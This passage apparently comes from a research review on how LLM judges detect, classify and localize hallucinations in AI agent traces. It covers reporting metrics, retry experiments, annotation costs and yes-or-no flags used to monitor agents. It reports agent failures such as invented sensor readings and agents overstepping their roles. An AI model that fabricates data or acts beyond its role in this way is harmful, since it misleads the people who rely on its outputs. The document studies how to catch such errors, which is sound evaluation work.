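Matching up the type names doesn't solve this. Belikova and Rykov compare several taxonomies for single texts and find that their categories overlap but don't match one to one. For example, RAGTruth's "baseless information" roughly corresponds to "out-of-article" errors in FRANK, but to either "invented" or "unverifiable" errors in FAVA-Bench. We therefore can't infer a judge's F1 on the FRANK or FAVA-Bench categories from its F1 on baseless information.

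It makes sense to record the most detailed labels that people can apply consistently, and to calculate the broader scores from them. If a judge marks the hallucinated words, a program can work out which steps and traces contain a hallucination, but a label on the whole trace doesn't show which step contains it. Likewise, a program can merge narrow types into broad ones but can't recover the narrow types afterwards.

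Belikova and Rykov support most of this by analyzing how benchmarks work. Their experiment covers only span scores on single texts, and they didn't test whether judges rank the same under different taxonomies. But results in other studies also support their analysis. For instance, HAD's strong results on its own test set didn't carry over to FaithBench. A claim that a judge is good at classification or localization in general needs results from at least two datasets that different teams built in different ways.

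### What to report

A short set of figures would cover most of these problems.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Detection precision and recall, and the false-alarm rate on clean traces | A high F1 can hide frequent false alarms, and developers need the separate rates to predict results on their own traces |
| Exact type match, and F1 for each type with its number of cases | An average can hide a type that the judge almost never recognizes |
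| Step accuracy, or first-error accuracy plus a score for all marked spans | The step where an error began and the full list of affected steps serve different repairs |
| Joint accuracy, as a share of all hallucinated traces and of those flagged | Together they separate missed hallucinations from wrong diagnoses |
| The share of all reports that are fully correct | It penalizes false alarms, which the two joint scores leave out |
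| The scores of a random guess and of the best fixed answer | Common types and predictable locations can make a weak judge look skilled |
| Agreement between independent people on presence, type and step | A judge can't be expected to match labels on which people themselves disagree |
| A 95% confidence interval for each main score | Small samples, especially of rare types, can produce large differences by chance |
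| The judge model, test date, prompt and taxonomy | A change in any of these can change the scores |

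## What are type and location labels worth?

Scoring type and location labels is worthwhile only if someone acts differently because of them. The main argument for recording types is that different errors need different repairs, and a developer who knows only that an agent hallucinated can't tell which repair to make. In the Chiller 6 trace, an agent reported anomalies after a tool had returned nothing, so a rule against summarizing empty results would help. An agent that invents a sensor reading needs its numbers checked against the data, and one that keeps doing another agent's job needs a narrower set of tools.

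*ProbeAgent* (2026), a system that explains failures and then writes new tasks to see whether the failures recur, relies on the same idea. In its example, an agent analyzes data but never exports the CSV file, and on another task queries a database but never exports the JSON file. In both tasks the agent finishes the computation without delivering the output, so one repair might fix both failures.

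Types can also show why one model does worse than another. On the same 42 industrial questions, reviewers in the study by Badave and colleagues found hallucinations in 52.4% of one model's traces and 64.3% of another's. The two models had similar numbers of procedural hallucinations (17 and 16) and factual ones (7 and 9), but the first had only 2 scope hallucinations and the second had 18. That difference gives a developer a reason to look at the agents' roles first, which the overall rates alone would not.

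The same applies to different kinds of work. In the retail traces of *AgentRx*, missing information about what the user wanted caused a third of the failures, but it caused none in the web and file tasks. Safety filters and blocked websites caused 20.5% of the web and file failures and none of the retail ones. Teaching the agent to ask more questions would help only with the retail tasks.

### Where to put the checks

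Badave and colleagues also counted where each type of hallucination occurred within a step.

| Type | Thought | Action | Observation | Response | Most common place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 26 | 57 | 5 | 32 | Action, 47.5% |
| Factual | 18 | 24 | 4 | 31 | Response, 40.3% |
| Scope | 18 | 22 | 2 | 21 | Action, 34.9% |
| Logical | 7 | 12 | 5 | 3 | Action, 44.4% |
| Referential | 11 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Thought, 44.0% |

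They conclude that checking actions would catch procedural hallucinations efficiently but miss many factual ones, and that checking responses would do the opposite. The counts support a weaker version of this, because no type has most of its entries in one place. A perfect check on actions would cover less than half of the procedural entries and 31% of the factual ones. A perfect check on responses would cover 40% of the factual entries and 27% of the procedural ones. Referential hallucinations have only one more entry in thoughts than in actions.

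The table may also obscure some real differences. It has 312 entries, but the reviewers assigned only 247 type labels, so some labels must be counted more than once. If a trace had two types and two locations, the table may include all four combinations, even if each type occurred at only one location.

Checking actions and responses would cover 69% of all entries, so a developer could reasonably start with those two checks without knowing any hallucination types. A check on an action can run before the tool does and prevent damage, while a check on the response can only keep a wrong answer from the user.

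### Do agents do better when they know what went wrong?

The best evidence that labels are useful would come from giving an agent a diagnosis and letting it try again. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reported an early version of this experiment, which tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. Language models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even unambiguous ones. But when they received the true location of a mistake, they could correct it, and their results improved on all five reasoning tasks.

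Those were 2023 models working on reasoning problems, not agents using tools. Finding the mistake remained the harder part for some time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble locating errors in math solutions even when they could see a correct solution. So a correct location can be valuable, but a judge may give the wrong one.

In AgenTracer, Zhang and colleagues gave failed runs from three agent systems to their trained judge, AgenTracer-8B, and passed its reasoning about the failure to the agents for their next attempt. After three rounds, the systems had improved by 4.8% to 14.2% on tests of general assistance, programming and mathematics. The comparison methods, Self-Refine and CRITIC, used criticism written by GPT-4.1 and did worse. By the third round, CRITIC had lowered one system's score on GAIA by 5.5%.

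The controls therefore received feedback, but the paper describes no condition in which agents learned only that their answer was wrong. Without that condition, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the diagnosis rather than from trying again. The agents also received the judge's full reasoning, not just a step number. That reasoning may have been useful even when the judge named the wrong step, as the same judge often did when tested on Who&When.

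*AgentDebug*, from 2025, locates the root cause of a failure and gives the agent corrective feedback. Its abstract reports a 26% relative improvement in task success across household tasks, web research and online shopping, but does not specify the control. Such an improvement could be a rise in the success rate from 50% to 63%, or from 10% to 12.6%.

A 2026 successor, *AgentDebugX* by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, has clearer numbers. It gave agents one more attempt at 73 GAIA tasks they had failed. Agents given a diagnosis of the root cause solved 13, compared with 4 to 6 for agents using three other self-correction methods. The seven-task lead over the best of these methods could still be partly luck. Here too, the controls received some form of correction rather than only being told that they were wrong.

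Other methods use the rerun to test a suspected cause. *DoVer* (2025) changes a run where it suspects a problem, and turned 18% of failed runs into successes on one dataset and 28% on another. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes single steps and reruns what follows, and reports that many failures can be repaired without starting over. With these methods, a wrong guess about location wastes a rerun but needn't mislead a developer. The experiments in *AgentRx* compare diagnoses with human labels but don't test whether a diagnosis helps an agent succeed.

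### A judge's step can be a bad place to restart

The most discouraging evidence about location comes from tests of much newer judges. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 47 failed runs of a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. They restored the agent's state at many points in each run, let the agent continue several times from each point, and counted how often it succeeded. They then asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 to name the first mistake in each run.

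The agent's chance of success didn't fall at 64 of the 95 tested steps that the judges named. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at 5 of 10 tested steps. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent lost its chance gradually over many steps, so no single step was a good summary of what went wrong.

Shen and colleagues then estimated the effect of abandoning a run at a given step and starting over with the remaining budget. Restarting at the best measured point would raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge picked would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. They also tried 240 real restarts at the measured points, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

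This comparison puts the judges at a disadvantage. It assumes that the measured method never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, while each judge interrupts successful runs at the rate it flagged mistakes in a sample of ten. The two GPT-6 judges flagged eight of the ten, so some of their loss comes from false alarms rather than wrong locations. The restarted agents also received no diagnosis, so the experiment tests location as a signal for when to give up on a run, not as advice to the agent. The measured method is impractical for everyday use because it needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run.

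### Types may work better as a checklist

The closest test of what type labels are worth gave agents a list of common failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) compared the fixed MAST list with one that language models drew up from each agent's own traces. The agents paused at set points, checked their recent steps against the list and repaired any problem they found. The table gives the share of software bugs the agents fixed.

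| Feedback | SWE-agent with GPT-5 (50 tasks, one run each) | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 tasks, three runs each) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 50% | 64.0% |
| Free-text self-criticism | 60% | Not tested |
| Fixed list of types | 68% | 67.3% |
| List from the agent's own traces | 70% | 70.7% |

In the SWE-agent tests, the three kinds of feedback used the same pauses and differed only in what the agent consulted. The agent solved four more tasks with the fixed list than with free-text criticism, and one more with its own list than with the fixed one. These differences are small for one run of 50 tasks.

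The same team found a similar order in a larger test, where GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly rewrote an agent system using diagnoses of its failures. The original system solved 84.6% of 655 mathematics and science olympiad problems. The rewritten version solved 87.9% with free-text feedback, 89.5% with the fixed list and 91.9% with the system's own list. Each figure comes from a single search, and the diagnoses included quotations from the failed runs, so the gains can't be attributed to the type names alone.

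The coding agents benefited from the checklist without anyone having to label each error correctly, so a list of types can be useful even if judges can't reliably assign them to particular errors. The list may simply remind an agent to look for problems it would otherwise overlook.

There is less evidence about human developers. In a survey for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), one practitioner called a list of fault types helpful because it "highlights where failures occur in the system". This opinion doesn't show whether the list helped anyone repair an agent faster.

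A better experiment would have the same agent retry the same failed runs under five conditions: with no message, or after being told "this is wrong", the step where the error occurred, the type of error, or both the step and the type. It would test the last three conditions with both human labels and a judge's labels, and give every condition the same budget. None of the experiments here separates the effects of these conditions.

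### What the labels cost

People take much longer to label traces than a judge does. In the next table, the times per trace for Who&When and TELBench and the total for TRAIL are calculated from the other figures.

| Dataset | What annotators recorded | Time per trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial traces | Presence, types, location and reasons | 8–12 minutes | 37–50 hours |
| AgentRx | Every failure, the critical step and its type | 20–24 minutes | 62.5 hours |
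| Who&When | The responsible agent and decisive step | About 27 minutes | About 84 hours |
| TRAIL | The span, type and severity of every error | 30–40 minutes | About 74–99 hours |
| TELBench | Every span with a harmful error | At least 45 minutes | Over 2,100 hours |

Seven annotators each spent more than 300 hours on TELBench, even though language models had already proposed the error spans. For a dataset with only one label per trace, adding a second independent label would roughly double the annotation time.

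These times don't show how much longer annotators need to label type or location in addition to giving a yes or no. Who&When has no type labels, yet its annotators spent slightly longer on each trace than *AgentRx*'s annotators, who recorded both type and location. Reading and understanding a long trace probably takes most of the time. If so, leaving out one label saves less time than labeling fewer traces.

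Types can also be added after the errors have been located. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* marked all the error spans in TELBench before assigning types. A language model then explained each error, and the paper condensed the explanations into 4,631 short reasons, grouped these into types and gave each span one main type. With this approach, annotators don't have to learn a taxonomy in advance, although a machine's type labels still need checking.

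### Translation evaluators tried dropping types

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have tested a cheaper kind of label. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an established method, trained experts mark the words in each error and record its type and severity. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) keeps the location and severity but drops the type, and has annotators score the whole translation too.

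Annotators using the simpler method agreed more with one another and with their own earlier labels than they did under MQM. They also worked 32% faster and needed no training in error categories. Using the marked errors alone gave worse results than combining them with the overall score, so even careful location labels didn't replace a judgment of the whole text.

The method soon spread. Professional translators used it in 2024 to label the entries in a major translation competition, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). But MQM is still used, for example in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026).

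Dropping type labels makes sense for ranking translation systems, because the ranking depends on the number and severity of errors. Someone repairing a system may still need to know what kinds of errors it makes. The 32% saving may not carry over to agents, since translations are much shorter than most agent traces and translation errors don't spread through later tool calls. The two methods also differ in more than the type labels, so we can't attribute the whole saving to dropping them.

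### When a yes or no is enough

A developer can withhold an answer or ask a person to check it without knowing the hallucination's type or location. Badave and colleagues found an apparently simple way to decide when to do so. Their traces come from AssetOpsBench, which gives each finished run five yes-or-no quality flags. When the flag for clear and justified reasoning was absent, 94.3% of traces contained a hallucination, compared with 9.1% when it was present.

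They scored each flag by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), as they did their trained models. AUC is the chance of ranking a hallucinated trace above a clean one, with ties counted as half. For a yes-or-no flag, it equals the average of the share of hallucinated traces it flags and the share of clean traces it doesn't flag.

The published rates imply that the clarity flag was absent from 149 of 154 hallucinated traces and present in 50 of 59 clean ones. Its AUC is therefore about (0.968 + 0.847) / 2 = 0.908. The best of the three trained classifiers reached 0.689. The LLM judge's yes-or-no verdicts would have an AUC of about 0.71, because the judge flagged half of the clean traces.

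However, the flag may not be independent of the human label. Badave and colleagues describe traces without the flag as lacking "clear, grounded reasoning", so a trace that fails one test will often fail the other almost by definition. They don't explain how reasoning is judged to be clear in AssetOpsBench. If a language model assigns the flag after reading the whole trace, the flag is another judge's verdict, and a well-designed question about clarity may work better than their hallucination prompt.

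Badave and colleagues recommend such flags for monitoring agents while they work, but AssetOpsBench sets them only when a run ends, which is too late to stop a harmful action. The analysis also left out 12 traces with missing flags, and the published counts imply that all 12 were clean. If all 12 lacked the clarity flag and a monitor treated a missing flag as a warning, the monitor's AUC would fall to about 0.84.

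The flag would also raise more false alarms than correct warnings if only 100 of 1,000 traces contained a hallucination, as in the earlier example. At the published rates, it would correctly identify 97 of those 100 traces but wrongly flag 137 clean ones. That may be acceptable if a warning only sends an answer to a reviewer, but such a warning would be a poor reason to shut down an agent automatically.

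Counting failure types can also help choose among several attempts at the same task. Cemri and colleagues checked five attempts at each of 17 computer-terminal tasks against a list of failure types. Picking the attempt with the fewest types would succeed 67% of the time, compared with 58% for a random pick. This choice depends only on how many types each attempt shows, not on which ones.

### Matching labels to decisions

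The most useful label depends on what someone plans to do with it.

| Decision | Label needed | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold an answer or send it to a reviewer | Presence | Few missed errors, and no more false alarms than reviewers can handle |
| Stop an agent before a risky action | Presence | A warning before the action, with very few false alarms |
| Try the whole task again | Presence | An attempt that costs less than the error |
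| Resume a run from the middle | Location | A step from which the agent can still succeed, which may not be just before the first mistake |
| Help a person inspect a long trace | Location | A step near the error, with the evidence against it |
| Choose which permanent checks to build | Type and location | Reliable counts from many traces |
| Rewrite an agent's instructions or tools | Type | Examples that show what went wrong |
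| Compare the overall reliability of two agents | Presence, and preferably severity | The same tasks and the same standard for both |

Decisions about permanent repairs depend on patterns across many runs, so a developer can make them from a sample. At 20 minutes each, labeling 100 randomly chosen hallucinated traces would take about 33 hours. If 30 contained a procedural hallucination, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that procedural hallucinations are much more common than a type found in 5 traces, but not that they are more common than a type found in 25.
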